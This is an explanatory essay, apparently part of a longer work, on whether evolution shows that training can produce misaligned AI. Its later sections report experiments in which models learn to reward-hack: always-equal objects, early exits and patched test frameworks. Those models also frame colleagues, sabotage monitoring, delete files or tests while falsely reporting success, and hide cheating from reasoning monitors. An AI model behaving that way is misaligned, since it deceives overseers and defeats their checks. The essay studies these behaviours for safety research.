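Natural selection works without any intelligence, yet it produced humans. People now know how genes spread, but most of them spend their lives pursuing other things, such as food, sex, status and company, and many use contraception. This is the best-known example from evolution in AI alignment. It suggests that selecting on even a flawless score can produce a mind that wants something other than a high score. This problem is different from the one with the hens, where breeders chose a bad proxy by scoring each hen on her own eggs.

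### From taste buds to AI systems

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, builds on a distinction made by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A fitness-maximizer would work out which action leaves the most descendants and take it. Real animals are adaptation-executers, which act on traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not doing so still helps them reproduce.

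Yudkowsky's example is the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago calories were scarce, and people who enjoyed rich food ate better and left more children. Calories are now cheap in rich countries, but the taste remains. Yudkowsky says that nobody whose aim was to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who got too many calories and too few vitamins would start to enjoy lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers.

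Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. The screwdriver exists because a designer had a screw in mind, but that idea stayed in the designer's head, and the screwdriver won't change shape to fit a different screw. Similarly, the taste bud exists because a long line of ancestors liked sugar and had children. But a person has only a sensor connected to circuits that make them want more of whatever they just ate, and nothing in this system refers to children. Today a love of chocolate can lead to weight gain, fewer dates, and therefore fewer children, the opposite of its effect on the ancestors.

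*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turns a similar distinction into a framework for AI. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective the system represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches for network parameters that score well. The network it finds may be an optimizer too, for instance if it compares plans and picks the best. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

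The network's internal objective only has to produce good scores in training. Suppose a system is trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score, so training can't distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system with the second objective would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door.

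In this scheme evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. A plant mostly carries out fixed responses that selection has favoured, whereas a person can plan, and so can do things no ancestor did, such as build a computer or decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues rely little on the comparison. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

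Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the gap between human desires and reproductive success. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a writer who uses the name TekhneMakre, quotes one such argument by Soares. He says that apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not start eating and mating for its sake, and they invented condoms. Soares expects the good behaviour of AI systems to fail in a similar way when their abilities increase suddenly, an event he calls the sharp left turn.

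Yudkowsky and Soares use the sweetener sucralose as an example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their reasoning. Selection favoured people who enjoyed sweetness because sweet food contained energy. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they made a substance that was sweet but had none of the energy. Developers likewise can't directly give an AI a wish to help people, so they reward outward signs of help, such as a user's approval. An AI with far more power than it had in training might secure those signs by drugging people. Or it might turn out to have an odd preference as far from human well-being as sucralose is from sugar.

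### The argument in steps

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effects on relatives who share them. With that definition, the argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds by selecting for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness, and they often act against it now that they can.
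3. Training an AI system for a goal X resembles this process in the respects that matter.
4. If a very capable AI system wanted something other than X, the result would be disastrous.

The first two premises lead to a weak conclusion, that selecting for X need not produce a mind that wants X. All four are needed to reach the strong conclusion, that training a very capable AI system for X will by default produce one that wants something else, and that this will end terribly. The strong conclusion depends mostly on premise 3, because human evolution is a single case. A single case can show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

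### Did evolution have a goal to miss?

Nobody wanted anything from human evolution, which LessWrong's *adaptation executors* describes as just a statistical fact about which ancestors reproduced. The word "misaligned" can therefore mislead here, because it suggests that someone wanted one thing and got another.

TekhneMakre began the dialogue defending the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, but had given up the word "misaligned" by the end. One of TekhneMakre's examples is a program that searches for chip layouts with short delays. The program reliably finds such layouts, but it has no preferences about the future that a chip could frustrate. TekhneMakre therefore distinguishes two relationships. An agent is "values-misaligned" with its maker if it pursues a goal at the expense of what the maker wanted. It is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected strongly for X and produced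 an agent that pursues Y. Only "selection-misaligned" fits humans and evolution.

The argument depends only on the second, so this objection mainly defeats a careless wording of premise 1. Gradient descent has no goals either, but the developers who run it do, so an AI system could be misaligned in both ways at once.

Cannell disagrees with the concession. He thinks evolution does optimize, in the sense that it keeps pushing populations towards genes that replicate well. He wants to judge humans by that standard, and he argues at length elsewhere that they do very well by it.

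### Is fitness what selection selects for?

Kaj Sotala wrote *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* against premise 1, and his argument goes deeper than the point about goals. He illustrates it with a person who owns 100 moths and likes pale ones. Suppose that one gene determines colour, each moth carries two copies of it, and the "light" version accounts for 120 of the 200 copies. The owner breeds all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If every breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of each version is the number of copies passed on for each copy at the start:

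light: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5.

The owner was selecting for pale moths. The two fitness values measure how strongly the owner's choices favoured one version of the gene. Whatever trait the owner preferred would have had the higher value, and the calculation would be the same if birds had done the selecting.

The trait that natural selection favours also keeps changing. Dark moths did better in English cities when soot blackened the surfaces they rested on, and pale ones did better again after the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin along with its antidote. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless, so selection removes that too, and then favours the toxin again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water,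 but when every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and produce less fruit.

Sotala concludes that selection favoured many particular desires in human ancestors at different times, rather than a single target, and he thinks people still have those desires. In one 2022 study, 78% of the people polled had children or wanted them. He also does not accept that contraception broke a link between sex and reproduction, because the desire for sex was never enough for reproductive success. Children need years of care to survive, and parents in some hunter-gatherer societies have limited their families by neglect or infanticide. Family size has also long depended on economics. Foragers have fewer children than farmers, because children are a burden to foragers but can work on a farm.

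Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, as one of Sotala's critics answered, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of the mother's energy. The same critic had a better example than condoms. A man who donates persistently to sperm banks can father hundreds of children with almost no effort, yet hardly any man tries. Sotala replied that ancestral men had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured an urge to use them. That is true, but it is also what Yudkowsky meant by executing adaptations, and it explains the gap between human desires and genetic fitness rather than showing that there is none.

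The objection defeats premise 1 in the form I have usually seen, which treats fitness as a fixed target, like the label on a training picture.

 It also weakens premise 2, since most people do want children. But it leaves the weak conclusion alone, and Sotala accepts that conclusion.

He rejects the pessimism about AI. He compares training with the selection that made people care about their offspring, because developers can keep rewarding the same thing throughout training. That desire has lasted through enormous changes in how people live. The comparison is reassuring only if developers reward what they want. If they reward approval, then by the same reasoning, AI would develop a lasting desire for approval.

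A lasting desire can also lead to new results. Another of Sotala's critics pointed out that broad desires, such as curiosity and the fear of death, don't specify how to satisfy them. Curiosity once led people to learn which plants were edible, and later to build rockets. Sotala answers that people in the distant past would have understood why anyone would want to explore the moon or end a disease. They probably would, but understanding the motive would not have helped them predict the rocket, and a designer has to deal with the results.

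### Are eight billion humans a failure?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts fitness as the standard and argues that humans meet it spectacularly. He gives a typical great ape species, which he counts as a mild success, a score of 1 and puts humans above 10,000. Human brains have mostly steered how the world changed over the last 10,000 years or so, and the number of copies of human genes grew enormously in that time. Cannell reasons that any difference between what brains pursue and what spreads genes therefore can't have reduced human reproductive success much.

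He also looks for failures. If intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, earlier species might have built cities, died out for lack of children, and left ruins, but archaeologists have found no such ruins.

TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large numbers as such. A gene might give its carriers slightly more offspring while each copy slightly reduces the offspring of everyone in the species. Such a gene will spread to the whole population, even if the species then goes extinct. A gene with the reverse effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. This assumes that the environment can support only a fixed number of animals, a limit that populations usually reach before long. People who could easily have more children and choose not to are doing badly by the standard of relative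 frequency.

Cannell considers this a quibble, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. He adds that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual failures prove nothing. TekhneMakre replies that it matters why they fail. An animal that dies young may have done all it could to reproduce, while a person on contraception is trying not to. The human population grew because people developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, and more children survived as a result. That growth tells us little about what people would do if they no longer needed children, or bodies, to get what they want.

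Cannell calls such forecasts circular because they assume the bad outcome they are supposed to support. He is right that no collapse has happened. One commenter on his essay put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and expected groups with more children to replace those with fewer. Selection would then correct the drift, but only if it continued to operate for many generations. Developers can't count on many more rounds of selection with an AI system that can resist correction.

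Cannell therefore objects to premise 4, the step from a gap to a disaster. He agrees that brains pursue a complicated proxy for fitness, but thinks the proxy was good enough. His optimism also depends on there being many AI systems, because he expects their errors to partly cancel out, as individual departures from fitness do in a large population. He says the comparison would break down if a single system took over. That would be like one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and he gives only a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score well on genetic fitness. Many systems might not help either if they were copies of one model, because their errors would not cancel.

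### Could a genome have specified the goal?

In January 2026 a LessWrong writer who posts as peralice argued against premise 3. Selection acts on genomes, which contain instructions for growing a body and a brain rather than an adult's aims. The brain then learns for decades in surroundings that the genome can't encode in advance. It may be impossible to write a genome whose every bearer will grow up wanting something as abstract as genetic fitness. If so, we can learn very little about AI training from evolution's failure to find one, because AI training adjusts the finished network itself. The AI counterpart to evolution would be trying to produce a well-behaved system by choosing only the network's layout and training settings, which nobody is attempting.

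One reply in earlier debates is that selection didn't need anything so abstract. People have always understood what grandchildren are, and an overriding desire for many of them would serve fitness far better than the mixture of desires people have. Selection instilled strong desires for food and sex, so it isn't obvious why it couldn't have instilled this one.

Peralice answers that an overriding desire for offspring might have backfired. People with other interests maintained communities, studied their environment and eventually industrialized, which multiplied the population. A commenter objected that nobody could measure this, and peralice agreed that it was the most speculative part of the argument. If a mixture of desires did serve fitness better than a direct desire for it, then selecting for X can favour minds that don't want X, even when minds that do are available.

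The point about genomes is stronger, and it seriously weakens premise 3. But more direct access to the network doesn't determine what the network will learn from its rewards, as the red door example shows.

Peralice accepts the weak conclusion but objects that people keep using evolution to support stronger ones when they could look at AI systems directly. This is like estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars while ignoring reports from the front.

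### What engineers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher William MacAskill also objects to premise 3. In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he accepts that evolution shows a system outside its training conditions may not do what its developers trained it to do, but he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard the problem is. Nothing in evolution aimed to produce animals that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers do care how their systems behave in new situations. They can test a system in many environments, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can shape one network in detail and look inside it, at least partly. They can also train against a desire for power or self-replication, while natural selection strongly favored the urge to multiply.

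Defenders of the book reply that Yudkowsky and Soares base the strong conclusion on more than evolution. Evolution supports the claim that training and final aims are linked in complicated ways. The book adds that some mismatches will be hard to see, some will be hard to fix, and others will appear only after a system has reflected on its aims or helped to build its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions, only an AI built by a fool would be fatal.

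Most of the disagreement is therefore about testing. The most important situation to test is one in which an AI system really could take control, but developers can't safely create it. They could try to fake it, but one defender of the book compares this to testing how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, since no one would believe the set-up. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of the book, praises its discussion of evolution but notes that the discussion almost entirely leaves out instrumental alignment, in which a system behaves well because doing so serves some other aim. Such a system would pass ordinary tests. MacAskill proposes proceeding in stages, with people and trusted AI systems together checking a slightly more capable system each time. That would make each step smaller, but it relies on the earlier systems being trustworthy.

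### The argument without evolution

In a 2025 reply to MacAskill, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but doubts that those tools will be enough if companies race to build superhuman AI. In his view, human evolution illustrates that, once a mind has become much smarter, the link between what a process trained it for and what it pursues is "complex and contingent by default". He denies that the argument is simply an inference from one failure to another.

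Bensinger then makes the same argument without relying on evolution. Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that together produce good performance under training conditions. Current AI systems show signs of these mixed drives, even when companies try hard to make them behave normally. When developers correct a problem, their fixes tend to mask it without removing its cause. His example is a model that behaves as intended until a user switches to Portuguese.

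This version avoids the objections to premises 1 and 2 because it makes no claim about genetic fitness or about whether humans count as a success. It also replaces premise 3 with claims about neural networks that researchers can test. The Portuguese example supports the claim that corrections can be narrow. It doesn't show that the model has goals its developers would dislike, since a system can fail in an unfamiliar language through incompetence. The strong conclusion needs evidence that trained networks acquire lasting aims of their own, that these aims persist after correction, and that they become more dangerous as the networks become more capable.

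## Training neural networks: how gradient descent differs from evolution

Researchers can test claims about trained networks directly by training some and examining the results. Nearly all training uses gradient descent, which, like natural selection, makes a long series of small changes that tend to improve a score. Natural selection acts on random mutations after they occur, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move every parameter before making each change.

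### One step of each method

Suppose a program has to learn that an apple costs 3 and a pear costs 4. Its two parameters, a and b, are its current guesses at the prices, and both start at 0. Its error is

(a − 3)² + (b − 4)²,

which is 25 at the start. The gradient is a list of how fast the error changes as each parameter rises, here 2(a − 3) for a and 2(b − 4) for b. At the start these are −6 and −8, so raising either guess would reduce the error, and raising b would reduce it faster. Gradient descent multiplies both numbers by a small constant, say 0.1, and subtracts the results from the parameters. The guesses become 0.6 and 0.8, and the error drops to 16. A second step takes them to 1.08 and 1.44, with an error of 10.24, and after ten steps the error is about 0.3.

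We can also try mutations on the same problem. The first gradient step moved the guesses by a total distance of 1, so each mutation moves them by 1 in a random direction, and we keep it only if the error falls. Slightly under half of the mutations help. Averaged over all of them, including the rejected ones, the error falls by about 2.7, compared with 9 for the gradient step.

With two parameters, mutation is therefore about a third as effective. Suppose there are 100 prices to learn and the starting error is again 25. A gradient step still cuts the error to 16, because it moves every guess a fifth of the way to its true value. But a random change to 100 guesses moves roughly half of them the wrong way, so only about one mutation in six now helps, and the average reduction in error is about 0.08.

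Smaller mutations do better. In the 1970s the engineer Ingo Rechenberg worked out the best mutation size for problems of this shape. By his formula, matching one of these gradient steps still takes about 1.1 trials per parameter at that size, or about 110 trials for a network with 100 parameters and 1.1 billion for one with a billion.

Computing the gradient also takes relatively little work. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through the network from the error and calculates the gradient for all the parameters together. This takes roughly three times as much work as calculating the error alone, however many parameters there are.

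The gap isn't always this wide. On a parity problem with many bits, the gradient carries almost no information either, and a score that only jumps between pass and fail has no useful slope. The gap can also be smaller because some parameters matter much more than others. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues improved language models with billions of parameters by random mutation, using about 30 mutants per round and adding up the mutations, each weighted by its score. Ordinary training had already given the models most of the abilities they needed, and probably only a few directions of change made much difference to the remaining tasks.

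### When mutations are very small

There is a close mathematical link between the two methods. A very small mutation changes the error by almost exactly the sum, over all the parameters, of

(gradient for that parameter) × (change to that parameter).

A rule that keeps a mutation only when this sum is negative keeps only mutations that point at least partly downhill. Their sideways parts are random and cancel out over many trials, so the average change points in the same direction as a gradient step. In 2021 Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small mutations, mutating a neural network and selecting by its error is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added.

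On this account, gradient descent goes where small mutations would have gone on average, but much faster. The speed doesn't make the score a better measure of what the designer wants.

Both methods can get stuck at a local optimum, although this seems to happen to large networks less than one might expect. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, notes that developers give networks far more parameters than they need to represent what they learn. The extra parameters give gradient descent other ways to move when it reaches a plateau. A network is stuck only if no change in any direction would improve it, and a larger network has more directions to try.

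Neither evolution nor gradient descent protects abilities that have stopped affecting the score. Cave fish lost their eyes, and a network that learns one task and then trains only on another usually loses much of its skill at the first. Erden regards this forgetting as a basic flaw of current methods. Developers can avoid it by mixing old examples with the new ones, though he doubts this would remain practical for a robot that has to keep learning all its life.

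### Who designs the learner?

The link between gradient descent and small mutations holds when the mutations change the network itself. But natural selection changes genomes, and each brain then learns a great deal on its own. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) calls natural selection the outer algorithm, which searches, and the brain it found the inner algorithm, which learns. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could learn to do roughly anything people can.) These terms roughly match Hubinger and colleagues' base optimizer and mesa-optimizer.

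Byrnes thinks AGI is unlikely to be built the same way, through an enormous search that turns up a learning system nobody designed or understands. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. In his preferred comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, the training run to a lifetime of learning, and the trained system to an adult.

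Part of his case is historical. People who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and then built the machines, rather than breeding body plans for a few thousand generations and selecting those that flew longest.

The better part of Byrnes's argument is about the number of trials. Automated search is good at designing things that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write. An image recogniser fits this description, because it can classify thousands of pictures a second and has to capture a great deal of detail about what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer to show whether it works, so a search can run only a few trials. It also rests on a handful of general principles that people can think of themselves. Byrnes adds that a learning system produced as a single black box would probably run far more slowly, since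 programmers couldn't see inside it to speed it up.

The obvious objection is that researchers already run automated searches for learning algorithms. Byrnes answered that such searches only tuned a few settings in an algorithm that people had written, and that none of the well-known algorithms had come from search. Two later searches did more than tune settings, although people designed the frameworks in which they ran. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues published Lion, a rule for updating networks that was found by an evolutionary search over short programs. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a rule for learning from rewards, also found by automated search, that beat the best hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games.

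Byrnes also conceded an exception. A trained language model can pick up a new task from the text in its context, without any change to its parameters, and gradient descent produced that ability without anyone programming it. He doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. The exception looks bigger now because current models do much of their hardest work this way, reasoning through long stretches of their own text while their parameters stay fixed.

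His distinction still supports peralice's point that training, unlike evolution, adjusts the finished mind directly. Direct adjustment doesn't make training safe, and Byrnes says he has no idea which of the two routes would make AGI easier to control.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope holds that if training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, then how people acquire their desires should be better evidence about AI than how their species evolved. Learning changes the brain's connections directly, as gradient descent changes a network's parameters, while evolution could change them only through the genome. Brains and large networks also have far more adjustable parts than a genome does.

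Pope also argues that human learning provides more evidence than human evolution. The human species evolved once, in surroundings we know little about. Billions of people have since grown up with different temperaments and experiences, and psychologists can study this development as it happens. When predicting what AI systems would value, Pope at first put roughly 60% of the weight on human learning and 4% on evolution. He later moved much of that weight to experiments on networks themselves.

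He also offers another explanation for why humans don't pursue genetic fitness. Selection can favour a trait only if individuals differ in it. No ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none wanted it more than others did, and selection could not favour that desire. Like peralice's argument, this doesn't explain why humans lack an overriding desire for grandchildren.

The lifetime comparison suggests that trained systems may come to want things other than their reward. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward system to the maximum but kill someone they love. Most people wouldn't press it, because they care about the person more than about the reward, even though they learned to care partly because that person's company was rewarding. So, as with evolution, selecting for X need not produce a mind that wants X, but the values learned within a lifetime are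 more recognisable. For example, someone who has loved dogs since childhood probably wouldn't get rid of all dogs after gaining great power.

But human learning starts from a reward system that evolution spent a very long time shaping. When a reader asked about a snake with human intelligence, raised and schooled among people, Pope agreed that it would probably come to value very different things, because its brain would reward different experiences. AI developers have to supply the reward themselves and have had a few years to get it right.

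### Is the simplest function the intended one?

A network learns only from the examples it gets, and many different functions fit all of them, including one that simply memorises them. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 pictures random labels, and standard image-recognition networks learned every label. When the labels are real, such networks usually do well on new pictures of the same kind, even though they could in principle memorise those labels too and fail on any new picture.

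Something must therefore favour general rules over memorised lists. One explanation is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis tested this by repeatedly setting the parameters of a small network at random, without training it. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. There are about 3 × 10^38 such functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice, but simple functions came up repeatedly. If this explanation is right, gradient descent finds simple functions partly because so many parameter settings produce them. Louis and others have argued that random mutation favours simple shapes in biology for much the same reason.

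Davis and Sabien disagreed about whether this tendency is strong enough to rule out strange systems that pass the same tests. Their dispute depends more on whether the simplest function that fits the data is the one the developer intended than on how strong the tendency is.

The preference for simplicity sometimes favours the wrong function. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right, which is simpler than looking for a coin and earned exactly the same reward.

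That case is easy to fix by moving the coin around during training. Running to the right then stops working, and "get the coin" becomes the simplest strategy that succeeds. This supports Davis's view that the choice of data is what matters. But the fix works only if the developer has noticed the ambiguity, which is easy to do in the coin example.

A harder and more worrying case is a model trained to be helpful by people who grade its answers. "Help the user" and "say whatever gets a good grade" lead to the same answers wherever the graders judge correctly, but where they make mistakes, the second fits the training data better. Simplicity might still favour helpfulness, since a model that has read a large part of human writing already has the concept. But it has also read a great deal about tests and about people who tell examiners what they want to hear. No theorem shows which of these is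 simpler for a given network, so researchers have turned to experiments.

### Training on tests that a model can fool

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which makes gradient descent more like selection. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic test scores each attempt, and gradient descent makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts correspond to variants in evolution. As with any selection rule, an attempt that passes the test without solving the task gets as much credit as one that solves it.

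In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic started with a language model that knew several ways to cheat on programming tests, either from its instructions or from documents added to its training. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. They reported that the model learned to cheat and afterwards also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding.

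Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. Their tasks allowed three cheats. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with, so that every check of the answer succeeds; quit with a signal meaning "no errors" before the checks ran; or alter the testing software so that failures appeared as passes. All three resemble the evolved programs that Lehman and colleagues collected, one of which deleted the files with the right answers.

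In one version, the researchers described the cheats in the instructions and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway, under most training settings. In another version, the researchers left the cheats out of the instructions but first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described them. Two of the four models then learned to cheat, and the other two never did.

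The spread to other kinds of misbehaviour was much less regular. After the second kind of training, one small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one scenario but disrupted monitoring in only 4% of trials of another. The larger model that had learned to cheat framed the colleague in 15% or 25% of trials, depending on the run. The largest model changed little when the cheats were in its instructions. The small model drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even when trained with the cheats disabled, and the invented articles made two of the models behave worse before any reinforcement. Golechha and colleagues therefore confirm that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but they don't show that it reliably does.

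A separate experiment at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated by changing tests, skipping them or writing in the expected answers. Before this training, the model almost never cheated. The researchers also used reinforcement to train a second model, o3-mini, to cheat on coding tasks, and it became more likely to sabotage oversight. The strongest feature they found inside a model that increased this sabotage was one that responds to descriptions of crimes.

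The preference for simple functions may explain why learning to cheat on programming tests can also lead to framing a colleague. "Behave badly" may be simpler to represent than "use these three tricks on programming tests and behave well everywhere else", and both fit the training. If so, the same preference lets a network generalise from both good examples and flawed tests. I don't know of an experiment that settles this, and the uneven results from the open models suggest that other factors matter too.

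### A penalty on the reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so an obvious way to stop cheating is to penalise any reasoning that mentions it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model, including Argon.

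During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how much cheating there was, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. In that run, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Cheng (2026), who drew attention to the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

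The drop in talk of cheating resembles what happened in Avida when Ofria tested programs and removed those that copied themselves quickly. The programs that remained were slow only during the test.

Golechha and colleagues found something similar without trying to suppress any words. In some runs they added a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch cheating have to be careful about anything in training that shapes that reasoning.

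### How often current models cheat

Researchers had pushed the models in these experiments towards cheating or trained them in unusual ways. Released models reflect whatever their developers did to prevent cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, measures how often released models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

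| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These averages are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large for this imprecision to explain.

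The rates also depend heavily on the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. Telling them not to cheat, with a list of forbidden methods and a threat of failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning. The UK AI Security Institute also tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

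Serious cases are rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of sessions each. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted all the tests. At these rates, a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would see dozens of such cases.

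Agents can also start cheating without an example to copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

All the models in Gray Swan's table were trained by gradient descent on large neural networks, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in most of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in only 0.8%. Gradient descent by itself therefore neither ensures that a model learns what its developer wanted nor makes cheating unavoidable. The difference has to come from how developers use the method, such as which tasks they train on, how easily a model can fool the tests, and how much effort they put into finding and fixing the flaws. Cheating rates also vary within companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's newer Opus model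 cheats less than a third as often as the one before it. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which of these choices caused the difference.

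## Language models that improve programs by trial and selection

Turing wanted an experimenter who could think of a promising change instead of waiting for a random one. Language models can now suggest such changes to computer programs. A model reads a program and proposes an edit, an automatic test scores the result, and the better versions become the starting point for the next round. These systems come closest so far to putting the strong claim into practice, because a person chooses a goal, writes a test for it and lets a simple rule run.

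### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, however poor, with marks around the parts that may change, and a function that scores any version of it. The user can also add advice, equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve then repeats a short cycle:

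1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others for inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks a language model for an improvement.
3. Apply the model's edit, which usually gives a passage of code and its replacement.
4. Run the new program and score it, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates cost little.
5. Store the program and its scores in the database.

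The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps programs of different kinds, so that the search doesn't settle too early. Two Gemini 2.0 models wrote the edits, a fast one that produced many and a stronger one that occasionally produced better ideas. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of suggestions, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines.

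AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it to 2 × 2 blocks, and again within each block, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. A few methods older than AlphaEvolve's took fewer than 49, but they can't be reused on blocks in this way. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, though other researchers have since found a variant without them. The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks, so matrices with 1,024 rows take about 10% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

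AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than mutating the methods themselves. Fifteen mutations turned a standard version of the program into one that found the record-setting method. Each program's score depended on the number of multiplications in the best method it found and on the share of random starting points from which it reached that method. A program could therefore score higher by becoming more reliable, even before it broke a record. Before checking a method, the evaluator rounded its entries to whole or half numbers, so a method that was only approximately right couldn't pass.

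Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%, often by very little. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, where the previous record was 592.

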